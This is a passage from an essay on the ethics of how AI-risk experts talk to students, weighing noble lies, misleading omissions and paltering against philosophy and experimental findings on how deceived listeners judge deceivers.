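All of this evidence is about topics such as tobacco, vaccines and carbon. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* says that comparatively little research has examined how audiences' views of AI risk change after they hear arguments about it. It surveyed the Harvard audience before and after the event, but everyone heard the same talk, so the survey can't show whether a hopeful ending works better than a grim one, or what either would lead people to do.

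A better test wouldn't be hard to run. The researcher could randomly assign students to three versions of her lecture. One group would hear only her 40% estimate, another would hear the estimate and something they could do, and the third would hear only "This is solvable, and you can help solve it." A month later, somebody could ask the students whether they had done anything, how they were sleeping, and what they think her estimate is. The last question would be the most useful for the dispute about honesty. If the third group answered "about 5%", her sentence would have conveyed a much lower estimate than her real one.

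Until someone does this, she has to guess from studies of other subjects, and the results for those closest to AI risk aren't encouraging. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied concerned health. Frightening messages about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while those about the environment or society had an effect of 0.06, though Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference between topics. The participants' ages are a closer match, since nearly half the samples were people aged 18 to 22.

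### Remedies that work and remedies that might

Even a perfect experiment on AI messages would not show whether the recommended actions work, which the health studies could take for granted. Researchers had established that the tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus long before anyone tested the leaflet. The health experiments therefore mostly show what happens when someone truthfully says that a known remedy works.

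Nothing is known to prevent an AI catastrophe. The researcher can recommend a career in alignment or a letter to a senator, but no trial has shown that either works. Experiments on persuasion also can't show whether a single student's efforts matter.

They can't answer it because a false efficacy message can persuade people too. An advertisement for a quack cancer cure describes a terrible threat and confidently offers a simple remedy, a combination that Witte's model predicts will persuade. In the 1950s, American schools showed children a film in which a cartoon turtle taught them to duck and cover if an atomic bomb went off. This might have protected a child several miles from the explosion against flying glass, but not a child close to it. The historian Guy Oakes has argued that such civil defence served largely to preserve the sense that the situation was under control. If so, the children's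 confidence was not evidence that ducking and covering would protect them.

Calling a response "defensive" also assumes there is a remedy. A smoker who refuses to think about lung cancer is making a mistake, because he could quit and would probably live longer. If nothing a student did could affect what happens with AI, she would lose much less by ignoring the lecture and enjoying her twenties. A speaker can say that students who turn away are responding badly only if she has reason to think the work she recommends might help.

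False encouragement would harm the students more than it harms most people in these experiments. Someone who gets an unnecessary injection has a sore arm for a day, but a student who changes her degree because of a lecture may live with the consequences for ten years.

The researcher can still stress what people can do, for example by naming a group that needs programmers and describing what it achieved last year. Bigsby and Albarracín advise speakers to "always include positive response efficacy information", meaning information that the recommended action works. That is good advice for someone promoting a vaccine, but a speaker on AI first has to find out whether she has any such information.

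## The case for a well-meant falsehood

A speaker who has no useful action to recommend could admit it, or she could decide that her students are better off not knowing. If the researcher puts the risk at 40%, she has little reason to lie to them, because she thinks the good outcome is more likely. But her estimate might rise to 95%, and she might stop believing that anyone in the hall could reduce the risk. If she then says "This is solvable, and you can help solve it" so that the students can enjoy the years they have left, she is lying to them for their own good.

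Plenty of kind people have lied to a dying relative, and a few philosophers have defended lying to a whole city.

### Plato's medicine

In *The Republic*, Socrates plans an ideal city and worries about what its soldiers will hear about death. A man who believes the underworld is real and terrible won't choose death in battle over slavery, so Socrates wants to control the people who tell such stories. Soon afterwards he compares falsehood to medicine. The gods have no use for it, but it can help human beings, so only doctors should handle it. Rulers may lie to enemies or citizens for the good of the city, but citizens must not lie to rulers, just as patients should not lie to their doctors.

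The noble lie comes at the end of the same book. Socrates wants the citizens to believe that their upbringing was a dream and that they really grew inside the earth. The earth is their mother, so they should defend their land and treat one another as brothers. In the story, the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. A ruler's bronze child must join the farmers, because an oracle says the city will fall when someone with iron or bronze in him guards it. Socrates hopes the story will make people care for the city and accept their places in it. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it, but thinks their descendants might.

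A doctor can prescribe well only if he knows what is wrong with the patient and what the drug does. Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and someone who understands neural networks may know little about how much bad news a nineteen-year-old can bear. Socrates also hopes that the rulers themselves will come to believe his story. A comforting lie about AI would do the most damage if it convinced the people who run AI companies or write the laws, because they might stop taking precautions.

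### Doing right in secret

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that an act may be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly. Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness it produces, and an act often has worse effects when people know about it, because others copy it or stop trusting whoever did it. Sidgwick thought this conclusion should itself stay fairly secret, since publicising it would also do harm. By his reasoning, the researcher may lie to her students if it comforts them and nobody ever finds out.

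Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it lets a ruling elite manage everyone else through beliefs it doesn't share. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, accepting that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or recommend in public.

Brad Hooker replied to de Lazari-Radek and Singer in *Publicity in morality*. He agrees that this follows if we judge every act by its consequences, and he notes that they see strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. Hooker prefers to judge acts by the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. A rule that let experts lie whenever they thought it best would do badly by that standard, because anyone who knew experts followed it would have no reason to feel reassured by them.

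A recent defence of secrecy is much more limited. In *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, Voiron and Puumala (2025) argue that people who believe one person's emissions make no difference to the climate may still tell others that they have a duty to cut their emissions, because total emissions will fall if enough people believe it. They even allow that someone who preaches this might secretly fly to a distant island for a holiday. But they rule out any deception about facts, and they say researchers shouldn't practise this kind of secrecy at all, because public trust in science is too valuable to risk. The AI researcher's lie would break both limits, since she is a scientist and "This is solvable" is a factual claim.

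Facts and principles are hard to keep separate, though. Voiron and Puumala suggest telling people that the average American's emissions cause great suffering or death to two future people, without explaining that those emissions do harm only together with everybody else's. They count this as exaggerating a moral principle, but most listeners would take it as a statement of fact.

### The best case for lying about AI

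The argument can appeal even to people who aren't utilitarians. The truth would make the students miserable, and they could do nothing with it. If it spread, people would panic and spoil whatever chance of survival was left. A lie would therefore be kind to the students and safer for everybody.

The harm from telling the students the truth would matter only if their distress were serious and lasting, and if the lie prevented it. Nobody has measured this. The students also hear about AI from many other people, and much of the public is already worried, so one cheerful lecture may not reassure them for long.

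The truth would be useless to people only if none of their votes, careers or protests could help and they had no private use for it either. A woman who expects to die within ten years might not spend most of them training to be a surgeon. She might move home to be near her parents, or decide differently about having a child. If a lie keeps her from making those choices, she has lost something even if nobody could have saved her. "You can help solve it" is also an odd way to comfort her, because it may lead her to spend years on work that the speaker thinks is futile.

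Panic can lower the chance of survival only if there is still some chance and the public can affect it. In that case, the public might also be able to raise it. A defender of the lie could answer that the public can do harm without being able to help. That might be true if a few specialists were close to a technical solution and only needed to be left alone. It is much less plausible if survival depends on laws and treaties, since politicians tend to approve those when voters are worried. Sociologists who study disasters, such as Enrico Quarantelli, have also found that people panic much less often than officials expect.

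The argument also depends on the speaker being right about the odds and on nobody exposing her. If the true chance of survival is 30% and not 5%, she may have reassured people who would otherwise have improved those odds. AI researchers are also bad at keeping this kind of secret, since they publish their estimates, talk to journalists and sometimes resign in public.

All of these assumptions are most plausible when disaster is very close. If missiles were twenty minutes away, few people would blame a teacher who told her pupils it was only a drill. The children would have no plans to change and no way to help, and she would not have to keep up the lie for long. Students who hear a lecture about a danger that may be years away may still have time to change their plans or help, and a lie told to them might have to be kept up for years.

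### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky took up this argument in his 2022 post on dying with dignity. An imaginary questioner asks him whether it would be better to lie, since that would keep everyone calm and bring Yudkowsky's side more resources.

Yudkowsky answers that if good people lied, their words would no longer carry information, and they couldn't coordinate with each other or with anyone else. A minister who asks a researcher whether a new model is safe learns nothing from "yes" if he knows she says comforting things whatever she believes.

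If the unforeseen luck Yudkowsky hopes for came, many people might have to act on it together. Those who had spent years assuring the public that all was well would have to explain that it never had been, that there was now a chance, and that everyone must help at once. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should believe them. Even if they could eventually persuade people, they might not have time.

He thinks people who propose such lies usually count only the most direct consequences. He compares them to someone who wants to rob a bank and thinks about the poor people he will help, but not about what happens to a society where people rob banks for good causes.

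These are strong replies to anyone who wants to lie routinely while there is still a chance of survival. They are weaker against a single lie that nobody discovers, and they don't apply if there is no chance left and nothing to coordinate. For that situation, Yudkowsky argues instead that there's no point in breaking one's ethics if it won't save the world. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. But someone who lies to a terrified student on the last evening only wants to help the student sleep, not to save the world. Yudkowsky says little against that, beyond his own wish to die speaking the truth.

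### What the deceived would say

Immanuel Kant rejected even the kindest lies. In a 1797 essay on a supposed right to lie from philanthropy, he argued that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is in your house. He held that every lie makes it harder for people to rely on what others say, and that a liar is answerable for what follows. For example, if you say your friend has gone out, and he has slipped out of a window without your knowing, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street.

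Hardly anyone now accepts Kant's verdict on the murderer, not even Alfour, who is otherwise strict about lying. But Kant's remark about consequences applies better to the lecture than to the murderer. A student who hears that all will be well may ignore a chance to help, or put off something she badly wanted to do, and the speaker would bear part of the blame. The students, unlike the murderer, have also done nothing to lose their claim to the truth. In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant further objects that a person I deceive cannot agree to how I am treating her, because she doesn't know what I am doing.

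Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), allows some lies but thinks liars are bad judges of them. They overrate the good a lie will do and underrate the chance of discovery and the damage to trust. She asks them first to look for a truthful way to get the same result, and then to consider whether reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive, could accept their reasons. (This is related to the publicity test, which asks whether a policy of speech would survive being known to everyone it affects.)

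A doctor can meet this demand by asking a patient early on how much he wants to know. The researcher faces several hundred people who would give different answers. Some would rather not know, and others would be furious to learn that she had decided for them, so no lie to the whole hall could be acceptable to everyone. She could instead announce that she will give her estimate in the last five minutes and that anyone who would rather not hear it can leave, which would spare those people without deceiving the rest.

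### How people take kind lies

In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) ran seven experiments to test how 2,260 people judge someone who lied to help them but had to guess what would help. Lupoli (2018) gives the details in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*.

In the first three experiments, participants learned that a computer had tossed a coin and that an anonymous partner would tell them how it had landed. (There was no partner, and the computer sent the message.) They then chose heads or tails. Afterwards they learned that a correct choice led to one prize and a wrong choice to another, which only the partner had known beforehand. The partner could therefore steer them to the second prize by lying about the coin. Sometimes the prizes were about equally attractive, so the partner had to guess which one they would like. At other times the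 second prize was plainly better, because it was two lottery tickets instead of one. Participants then rated the partner's moral character from 1 to 7.

| Prizes | Partner lied | Partner told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A safer or a riskier gamble | 3.62 | 4.94 |
| One or two tickets for the same gamble | 4.54 | 3.99 |
| A chance of a McDonald's or a Whole Foods gift card | 3.50 | 5.26 |
| A chance of $10 today or of $30 in three months | 3.67 | 5.40 |
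| One or two tickets for the same cash prize | 4.70 | 4.50 |

People did not mind a lie that got them an extra ticket. They thought much less of a partner who had lied to choose a gamble or a meal for them. They doubted that such a partner meant well and felt that the lie had violated their autonomy.

Their doubts about his motives were mostly unfair. When 148 other people took the partner's role, 44 lied, and those who did tended to agree that they had chosen what was best for the other person. Lupoli had found in earlier experiments that compassion makes people more likely to tell kind lies, so a speaker who cares deeply about her students may be especially tempted to tell them one.

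In the fourth experiment, 223 people said beforehand which prize they preferred. Those who got it through a lie were still less satisfied than those who got it through the truth. In the fifth, some partners explained themselves with the message "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." Participants thought better of the character of liars who sent this message, but punished them just as much as liars who didn't. Out of a possible $10, participants took away an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest partners.

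One scenario in the last experiment resembles the argument about AI. Participants imagined that a local official had denied rumours of a security threat, and that they learned weeks later that he had known the threat was real. Some of them also read that he sincerely believed the public could do nothing about it and would be better off not worrying. Those participants rated his character at 3.65, still slightly below the middle of the scale, and the others rated it at 3.27. Nobody rated an honest official, so the experiment doesn't show how much the lie lowered his rating.

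These experiments are about lies that were found out, and they mostly involved a few dollars or an imaginary story. Emma Levine went on to study which lies people approve of. Her *Community standards of deception* (2022) reports that people find deception ethical, and want to be deceived themselves, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. By this she means pain from a truth that the listener can't learn from or use.

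In one study, which her business school, Chicago Booth, describes in a summary, participants read about a manager who knows that an employee will lose her job within a month. The employee drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants thought the manager could lie to her. When they read that she was getting married the next day, 52% did. Levine found eight situations in which most people accepted a lie:

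- The listener is emotionally fragile.
- The listener is close to death.
- The truth would confuse the listener.
- The lie helps the listener save face in public.
- The lie helps the listener concentrate on something important.
- The matter is subjective.
- The matter is trivial.
- The listener can't control the situation.

Most people held this view whether they imagined themselves telling the lie, hearing it or judging it from outside.

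This partly supports the noble lie, because the students cannot control a catastrophe that nobody can prevent. But the manager can tell the bride the truth after her honeymoon, before she has made any large decision, whereas the researcher would have to keep up her lie for years while the students chose careers and had children. The students would also disagree about whether the truth was useless to them. For those who could have used it, the researcher's lie would be like the lies in Lupoli's experiments, where the liar guessed what somebody else wanted.

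Levine also supports part of Yudkowsky's case. She says a kind lie can make people more confident that the liar will help them in future, but any lie makes them less likely to believe what the liar says. That loss of belief is a bigger problem for a scientist than for a friend, because people come to a scientist mainly for information.

### The advice on masks

People often cite the early advice on masks in the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of a noble lie that went wrong. On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective" at preventing ordinary people from catching the virus, and that health workers needed them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious disease, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that there was no reason to be walking around with a mask.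 On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised Americans to wear cloth face coverings in public places where they couldn't easily keep their distance.

In June Fauci told the news site TheStreet that officials had been concerned about the short supply of masks. His critics took this as a confession that officials had lied to save masks for hospitals. But Fauci also said the evidence had changed, because scientists had learned that many people without symptoms spread the virus and that cloth masks helped. In a private email on 5 February 2020, he advised Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, not to wear a mask on a trip, saying that drugstore masks did little to keep the virus out. He had no reason to deceive her for the sake of one mask, so he probably believed this advice when he later gave it to the public.

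Even if nobody lied, the message was hard to believe. In The New York Times that March, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out that if masks protect nurses, they presumably do something for shoppers. Officials could have said that masks might help a little and that nurses needed them more. Bok wants people to look first for truthful alternatives like this one.

Fauci came closer to a noble lie later that year, when he discussed how many people would have to be immune for the epidemic to die out. He told The New York Times in December that he had raised his public estimate partly because polls showed that more Americans were willing to be vaccinated. "I can nudge this up a bit," he recalled thinking. He stressed that nobody knew the true figure, so he was choosing within a range he considered plausible. Still, he let public attitudes influence a number that the public took to be scientific.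 A speaker who adjusts her stated estimate of the chance of AI doom to suit her audience would be doing the same.

Trust in Fauci and the CDC fell during 2020, especially among Republicans. It is hard to say how much the mask advice contributed, because President Trump was also attacking Fauci and people were angry about closed schools and businesses.

### Who defends it

In the AI debate, the noble lie is mainly something people accuse each other of, and it is hard to find anyone who openly argues for telling the public a comforting falsehood. Yudkowsky had to invent a questioner to raise the idea. When Leahy and Alfour accused their allies of lying, Christiano denied the charge and did not defend the practice. Even if Coxon is right that AI executives hide their fear, their silence would hardly be noble, because they also have companies to protect.

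Some experts may tell such lies even though nobody openly defends doing so, since a follower of Sidgwick would keep quiet about it. But anyone who reasons this way can dismiss every hopeful expert as a liar, including those who mean what they say. Experts can partly protect themselves by giving reasons for their hope, as Karnofsky did, because readers can check those reasons without knowing whether the expert is sincere.

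## When selective emphasis misleads

An expert who gives true reasons for her hope still has to choose which ones to give. A researcher who has read several hundred papers and has an hour with her students must leave out nearly everything she knows. Every lecture leaves things out, so omission alone doesn't make one dishonest, just as a doctor can honestly explain a broken wrist without listing the intact bones.

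An omission deceives people only if it causes them to start or keep believing something false. To tell whether it will do that to the students, we need to know how people infer what a speaker thinks from what she says.

### What the students infer

The standard account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He observed that people in a conversation usually cooperate to some degree, so each expects the others to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires. He divided this expectation into more specific maxims. The maxim of Quantity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, is to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more.

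Listeners use the maxims to work out what a speaker means beyond her words. In one of Grice's examples, a professor writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. He says only that the pupil has excellent English and comes to tutorials regularly. The reader knows that the professor could and should have said more, so she concludes that he thinks the pupil is bad at philosophy.

Students who hear "This is solvable, and you can help solve it" can reason in the same way:

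1. She is an expert, and she has come to tell us about the danger from AI.
2. People in her position mention the most important facts unless something stops them.
3. A 40% chance of catastrophe would be one of the most important facts, and she could have mentioned it in five seconds.
4. She didn't, and nothing seems to have stopped her.
5. So she doesn't think the chance is anywhere near 40%.

Hardly anyone will go through these steps deliberately. A student will just come away with the impression that the expert wasn't very worried.

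The students may be wrong to think that nothing stopped her from saying more. Grice also has a maxim against saying things without adequate evidence, and a student who knows how weak the evidence is might suppose that she keeps quiet for that reason. A careful listener might also hear some doubt in the word "solvable", since an expert who expected success could have made the stronger claim "We're going to solve this". But most people don't listen that closely, and "you can help solve it" sounds confident.

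How much the students infer from her silence about the odds also depends on the purpose of the talk. If she has come to explain how to apply for a summer research programme, they won't expect her to give odds and will infer little. They will infer a lot if the talk was advertised with the question "Will AI end in catastrophe?"

### Is misleading better than lying?

Even if the students leave thinking the danger is small, the researcher never told them so, and many people would count that in her favour. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler gives the example of Judith, who finds her brother's cake disgusting and tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week. The only other dessert she had was badly burned. Judith knows she is deceiving him, but she thinks a lie would have been worse.

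Jonathan Adler, who also thought lying was worse than misleading, traced one explanation to Kant. Adults are rational and responsible for the conclusions they draw. Someone who is lied to only has to take the speaker's word, but Judith's brother had to infer that she liked the cake, so the mistake is partly his own. This is not much of a defence for the researcher, because her students made an inference that speakers constantly rely on listeners to make. She knew it was wrong, and they had no way to tell.

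Jennifer Saul thinks that lying is generally no worse than misleading. As Webber (2023) summarises her argument, a lie and a misleading statement can have the same intention and outcome, and both work through the ordinary rules of conversation. One of her cases, retold in Viebahn's *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (2021), is about a dying woman who asks after her son. Her visitor saw him yesterday and knows that he has since died. The visitor could lie and say "He's fine", or could truthfully say "I saw him yesterday and he was fine". It is hard to believe that choosing the second sentence makes the visitor a better person. Saul allows exceptions in a few special contexts, such as the witness box, according to Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*. Otherwise, she says in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), a person who feels she must deceive someone might as well lie.

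Webber also describes Clea Rees's view that misleading is generally worse than lying. She argues that a liar abuses only the listener's trust in what the speaker asserts, while a misleader abuses the listener's trust in what the speaker implies as well.

Webber thinks lying is worse than misleading because it does more damage to the speaker's credibility. He argues that people who catch a speaker lying can't trust anything she says, but they can still trust her explicit statements if she only misled them. In 1997 the BBC interviewer Jeremy Paxman repeatedly asked the politician Michael Howard whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. Howard never said yes or no. He looked evasive, but viewers also learned that he would go to great lengths to avoid an outright lie. Similarly, if the researcher's students found out about the 40%, she would keep some credibility,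 but they would have to check everything she said afterward for loopholes.

Berstler rejects the Kantian explanation and defends the distinction between lying and misleading on grounds of fairness. Words keep their meanings because people generally use them truthfully and trust others to do the same. A liar benefits from this practice without doing her share to maintain it, whereas Judith does hers, since her sentence was true. Berstler concludes that there is always one more reason not to lie than not to mislead.

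But Berstler also thinks misleading is usually wrong. In another of the paper's examples, Professor Smith hates his student John and finds a devastating error in John's essay. When John asks what he thinks, Smith says, "You raised such important questions", hoping John will present the essay at a conference and embarrass himself. Lying to John by calling the essay strong would have been a little worse, but misleading him was still wrong.

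So the researcher can't defend herself just by pointing out that everything she said was true. Leahy and Alfour also can't show that she did wrong just by using the word "lie" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats the definition of lying and its wrongness as separate questions. In *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, Barber (2019) complains that philosophers have focused so much on comparing lying with misleading that they have overlooked the wider category of dishonest speech. The researcher's lecture might belong in that category whether or not a lie would have been worse.

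### Half-truths and hidden doubts

The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a half-truth as one or more true statements that stress the facts on one side of an issue and ignore or play down those on the other. A researcher would be telling a half-truth if she described three safety methods that worked last year and left out the seven that failed. Spin is an interpretation of events, usually one that suits the speaker, who may or may not believe it. The researcher would be spinning if she called last year "a breakthrough year".

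Selective emphasis doesn't have to deceive anyone. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Buyers expect an estate agent's brochure to leave out the damp, so few conclude that there isn't any. Students are less likely to discount what a visiting scientist says, so the same selectiveness from her would mislead them more.

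One of Carson's cases resembles the researcher's. A man believes a claim but knows of serious reasons to doubt it. He asserts it on a solemn occasion without mentioning those reasons, intending his audience to think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Lying and Deception* agrees with Carson that this is attempted deception, because the man wants people to believe something false about the evidence. Likewise, the researcher may sincerely think the problem is solvable and still deceive her students about how strong her reasons are.

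Carson also thinks that silence can be deceptive when people clearly expect to be told something. His example is a tax adviser who doesn't mention an exemption that she knows would save her client a lot of money. The reviewer replies that the client's expectation doesn't prove that the adviser intends to deceive him. This seems right, since she might have forgotten the exemption. But if she remembers it, knows that he will assume there isn't one, and lets him sign the form, she does seem to intend to deceive him.

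Carson distinguishes two senses of honesty. The first is a strong reluctance to lie or deceive, and the second adds a willingness to reveal information. He defends only the first as a virtue. A speaker who accepts his view may keep her estimate of the risk to herself, as long as her silence doesn't give people a false impression of it.

### How the misled judge it

Paltering is deliberately using true statements to create a false impression. In January 1998 Bill Clinton told an interviewer who asked about Monica Lewinsky, "There is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense was accurate, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

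*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering in negotiation. In a pilot survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies. 32% thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied.

People are more willing to palter (mislead with true statements) than to lie, even when paltering is less likely to earn them money. In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Everyone could tell the truth, which gave them a 30% chance of making the sale and earning a $1 bonus. Some could instead say that the car had never had problems, which raised the chance to 80%, and 55% of them did. Others could instead say that it drove smoothly and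 had started the week before in freezing weather. This raised the chance only to 60%, but 71% of them did it.

In the second experiment, 80 students each sold an imaginary plot of land, face to face, to a buyer who secretly worked for the experimenters. The land was worth far more for shops and offices than for houses. When the seller asked how he would use it, the buyer admitted that he planned a commercial development, lied that he planned houses, or paltered by saying that his firm had only ever built houses. Sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would take, learned the buyer's real plans, and rated his honesty from 1 to 7.

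| | Buyer told the truth | Buyer paltered | Buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who thought he planned a commercial development | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Average lowest price | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Honesty rating once they knew | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |

The palter deceived sellers about as well as the lie did. Sellers rated the palterer's honesty slightly higher than the liar's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Saul would have expected something like this. The result suggests that people who learn they were misled take little comfort in the fact that what they heard was literally true, though it doesn't prove her view about morality.

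Two further experiments compared how palterers and the people they misled judged the same act. In one, 258 people imagined either selling a car by paltering about its engine or buying the car and later learning about the paltering. On a scale from 1 to 7 that combined honesty, trustworthiness and deceptiveness, sellers rated themselves 3.42 on average and buyers rated them 2.49. In the other, 98 pairs negotiated over the land by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, and sellers who had learned the truth rated it at 2.8.

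In the chat experiment, buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than the sellers rated them, at 6.1 against 4.6, so part of the gap may come from people's general tendency to think well of themselves. But only about half of these buyers told the truth when the seller asked, and a fifth of them paltered, so they are an imperfect comparison group. The evidence that paltering itself widens the gap is fairly weak, though there is better evidence that palterers underestimate how dishonest they will look.

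One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after an investigation into manipulated data in other papers. She denies wrongdoing. Many Co-Authors' page *Living #49* records who collected the data for this paper. Three of her four co-authors say there that she took no part in collecting data for the six experiments, and the fourth doesn't know. The same three say she was involved in the survey of executives, so that survey deserves less weight.

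All of these palterers also stood to gain money at somebody else's expense, whereas the researcher wants to help her students, so they might judge her less harshly. But people in Lupoli and colleagues' experiments resented even well-meant lies when the liar had guessed what they would want, and she is guessing that her students would rather not know.

### Four questions

A speaker can't rely on her own sense of having been honest, because palterers have it too. She can ask herself these questions instead:

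- What will listeners conclude that she believes?
- Does she foresee that they will conclude this?
- Will they rely on it when they make decisions?
- Would she correct it if somebody asked?

Suppose the researcher gives the same talk in three halls, never mentions the odds, and hands out slips of paper at the door asking students to guess her estimate. These invented figures show what might happen.

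| Students | Typical guess before the talk | Typical guess after it | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried | 1% | 5% | 39 points | 35 points |
| Moderately worried | 20% | 5% | 20 points | 35 points |
| Very worried | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0 points |

She never stated her estimate, but she has not misled the very worried students about it. She has misled the moderately worried ones, whose idea of her estimate was more accurate before she spoke. The unworried ones are slightly better informed than before, but they still think she puts the risk at 5%, and they now think they heard that figure from an expert. Carson considers definitions of deception that include causing people to persist in a false belief, and her talk might well do that.

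A speaker may say she foresaw the listener's error but didn't intend it. Carson takes this distinction seriously, and describes a witness who gives false testimony because the defendant will otherwise kill him, and who doesn't care whether the jury believes it. The distinction matters less when the speaker could correct the error in one sentence and decides not to.

Her reason for leaving out the number also helps show what she intends. Suppose she wants the students to sleep better. If they are comforted by hearing that hundreds of capable people are working on the problem, they could hear her 40% estimate too and keep much of that comfort. But if they are calm only because they think she puts the risk at 5%, her kindness depends on a false belief, and she intends them to hold it even if she never thinks of it that way. A speaker may choose what to emphasize for her listeners' wellbeing,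 but their comfort shouldn't depend on misunderstanding what she thinks.

Because the test requires reliance, the researcher doesn't have to disclose trivia such as Filan's iron supplements. But suppose one of the students has a place at law school and would give it up to work on AI safety if she thought an expert put the risk above 20%. After hearing the talk, she guesses that the researcher's estimate is 5% and becomes a lawyer. The researcher has in effect made that choice for her. Carson thinks deception is harmful in this way because people can't effectively pursue their own ends if they act on false beliefs.

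A willingness to answer questions is a good sign, but it isn't enough. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on selling a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who didn't ask about problems never heard about the fault. Students who think they already know roughly what she believes have no reason to ask.

She will often have to guess what people conclude, and a few will misunderstand even a plain statement, so she only needs to take reasonable care. If she says "40%" clearly and a student mishears it as 14%, she hasn't deceived him.

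### Applying the questions

In a talk about careers, whether she may omit the odds depends on what the students are deciding. If they have already chosen AI safety and want to know which courses to take, they probably won't infer much from her silence, and it won't change what they do. If they are deciding whether to enter the field, they will rely on their impression of how serious she thinks the danger is. She has already raised the subject of success by calling the problem "solvable", so it is natural for them to assume she thinks the odds are good. She could give her estimate, or say, "I'm leaving out the odds today, and you shouldn't take that as a sign that I think they're good. Ask me afterwards if you want my number." This may worry some of them, but it stops them from concluding that she thinks the risk is small.

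She may also lead with progress and give the odds later. A surgeon can explain an operation before its risks without deceiving the patient, provided he covers the risks before the patient signs. The students may remember the cheerful half better, so she should state the 40% as prominently as the progress. Fifty minutes of good news followed by "of course, some researchers put the risk as high as 40%" would fail the test. The phrase "some researchers" also suggests that she isn't one of them, when she is.

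Suppose a distressed student comes to the researcher's office one evening and says she can't stop thinking about AI, but doesn't ask about the odds. The researcher's aim is then to help her through the evening. Questions about how she has been sleeping and whether she has friends nearby won't lead her to think the risk is 5%, so the researcher can leave the number out. Saying "Don't worry, it will be fine" would be dishonest, because the researcher doesn't believe that forecast. The odds would become relevant if the student said she was about to leave university because she assumed the researcher expected everyone to be dead by 2030.

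Selective emphasis is easier to judge when it answers a direct question. Suppose a student asks a researcher, "What do you think the chance of catastrophe is?" and she replies, "There are brilliant people working on this, and I've never been more excited about the field." Both statements may be true, but as an answer they suggest that the chance is low. She can foresee that, she knows the student wants her estimate, and she has passed up the chance to correct him. People also judge their own evasions more harshly in this situation. In the last experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 255 people imagined having paltered, or misled someone with true statements, about a car's engine. Those who imagined doing so in reply to a direct question rated their own honesty and trustworthiness lower (2.74) than those who imagined volunteering the same words (3.41).

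She doesn't have to name a number. If her estimate isn't settled, she can say that it moves between 25% and 55% from month to month. She can also openly refuse to answer, though the student may then correctly infer that her estimate is high.

### Grim messages

The same applies to speakers who leave out the good news. Suppose another lecturer also puts the risk at 40%, but wants to shock students into action. She describes AI agents that escaped from a test, quotes the most frightened people she can find, and explains three ways safety methods might fail. Everything she says is true. If the students leave thinking she puts the risk at 95%, they are off by 55 points, compared with 35 points for the students who left the hopeful lecture guessing 5%.

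A student who wrongly thinks an expert expects nearly certain doom might also drop out, stop saving money or decide against having children. The lecturer may have wanted only to recruit people, but if they join because they think she is almost certain of disaster, she depends on a false belief just as the comforting speaker did.

Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, points out that statistics don't have to be false to mislead people. LibreTexts' *Telling Only Half the Truth* gives the example of a newspaper headline, "Former Mental Patients Suspected in 14 Killings in County". The headline concerned at least five people but gave no idea of how many former patients had hurt nobody. A lecturer on AI would be doing much the same if she quoted the three Chalmers professors' 60–80% without adding that they were the most pessimistic people in their survey.

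If a student asks her whether there are any grounds for hope, she shouldn't reply only that no company has a method proven to work on a superintelligence. That may be true, but the student asked for grounds for hope, and she presumably has some, since she thinks there is a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

A lecturer who believes the risk is 95% doesn't mislead her audience by sounding gloomy. She might still mislead them about the evidence, as Carson's man did, if she let them think most experts agree with her. She could avoid this by saying, "I think it's about 95%. Most researchers who answer surveys give much lower numbers, and I'll explain why I think they're wrong."

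## Is it true that one person's efforts matter?

A speaker can give her honest odds and still mislead her listeners about how much they can do. When the researcher tells a hall of three hundred students "you can help solve it", "you" can mean one student or all of them. Some will take her to mean that people working together might solve the problem, while others will picture themselves solving it.

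Someone who says "you can make a difference" might mean any of these:

1. The outcome isn't settled.
2. People working together can change it.
3. Your effort would raise the chance of success.
4. Your effort will probably be decisive.

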